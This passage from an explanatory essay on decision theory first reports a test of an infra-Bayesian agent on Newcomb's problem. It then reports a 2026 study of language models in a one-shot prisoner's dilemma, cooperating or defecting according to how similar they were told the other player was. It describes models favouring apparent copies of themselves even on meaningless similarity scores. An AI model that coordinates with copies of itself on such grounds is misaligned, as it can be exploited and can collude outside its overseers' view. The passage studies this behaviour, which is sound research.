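Raising p increases the payoff when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or when α > 0.55. The agent was tested at accuracies from 0.5 to 1, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes. It consistently chose the best policy, taking both boxes below the threshold and one box above it.

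This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they acknowledge, it had nothing to learn. The test shows that a program that compares whole policies and knows how the predictor responds to them can find the most profitable one. It doesn't show that an agent could discover from experience that it was facing a predictor. It also doesn't distinguish the infra-Bayesian agent from a follower of EDT, who would also take one box.

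Language models come closer to the case of agents meeting their copies, since many users run the same model. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and sampled every decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, betrayed the other player essentially every time. Six of the nine always betrayed at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed the other player at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven cases out of ten, and stopped cooperating as similarity rose further.

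Kundu and colleagues model this behaviour by supposing that when one agent changes its strategy, a similar agent makes the same change with probability b. In the token trade, suppose both players plan to give. A player who keeps the token instead can expect 100b + 300(1 − b) = 300 − 200b dollars, which is less than the $200 from giving when b is above one half. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their own version of the prisoner's dilemma, and note that a causal decision theorist would reject the calculation.

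The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated it as noise. Even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An agent that cooperates on such grounds is easy to exploit, because a rival only has to invent a high score.

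Real similarity scores depended heavily on the choice of questions. When Kundu and colleagues gave the models scores based on how often they agreed on moral dilemmas, the models mostly cooperated and earned an average of 1.73 points. When the scores came from a very difficult academic exam, on which the models' answers differed more, the same models nearly always defected and earned 1.02. Estimating how often an AI system will meet something like a copy of itself therefore requires deciding which similarities matter.
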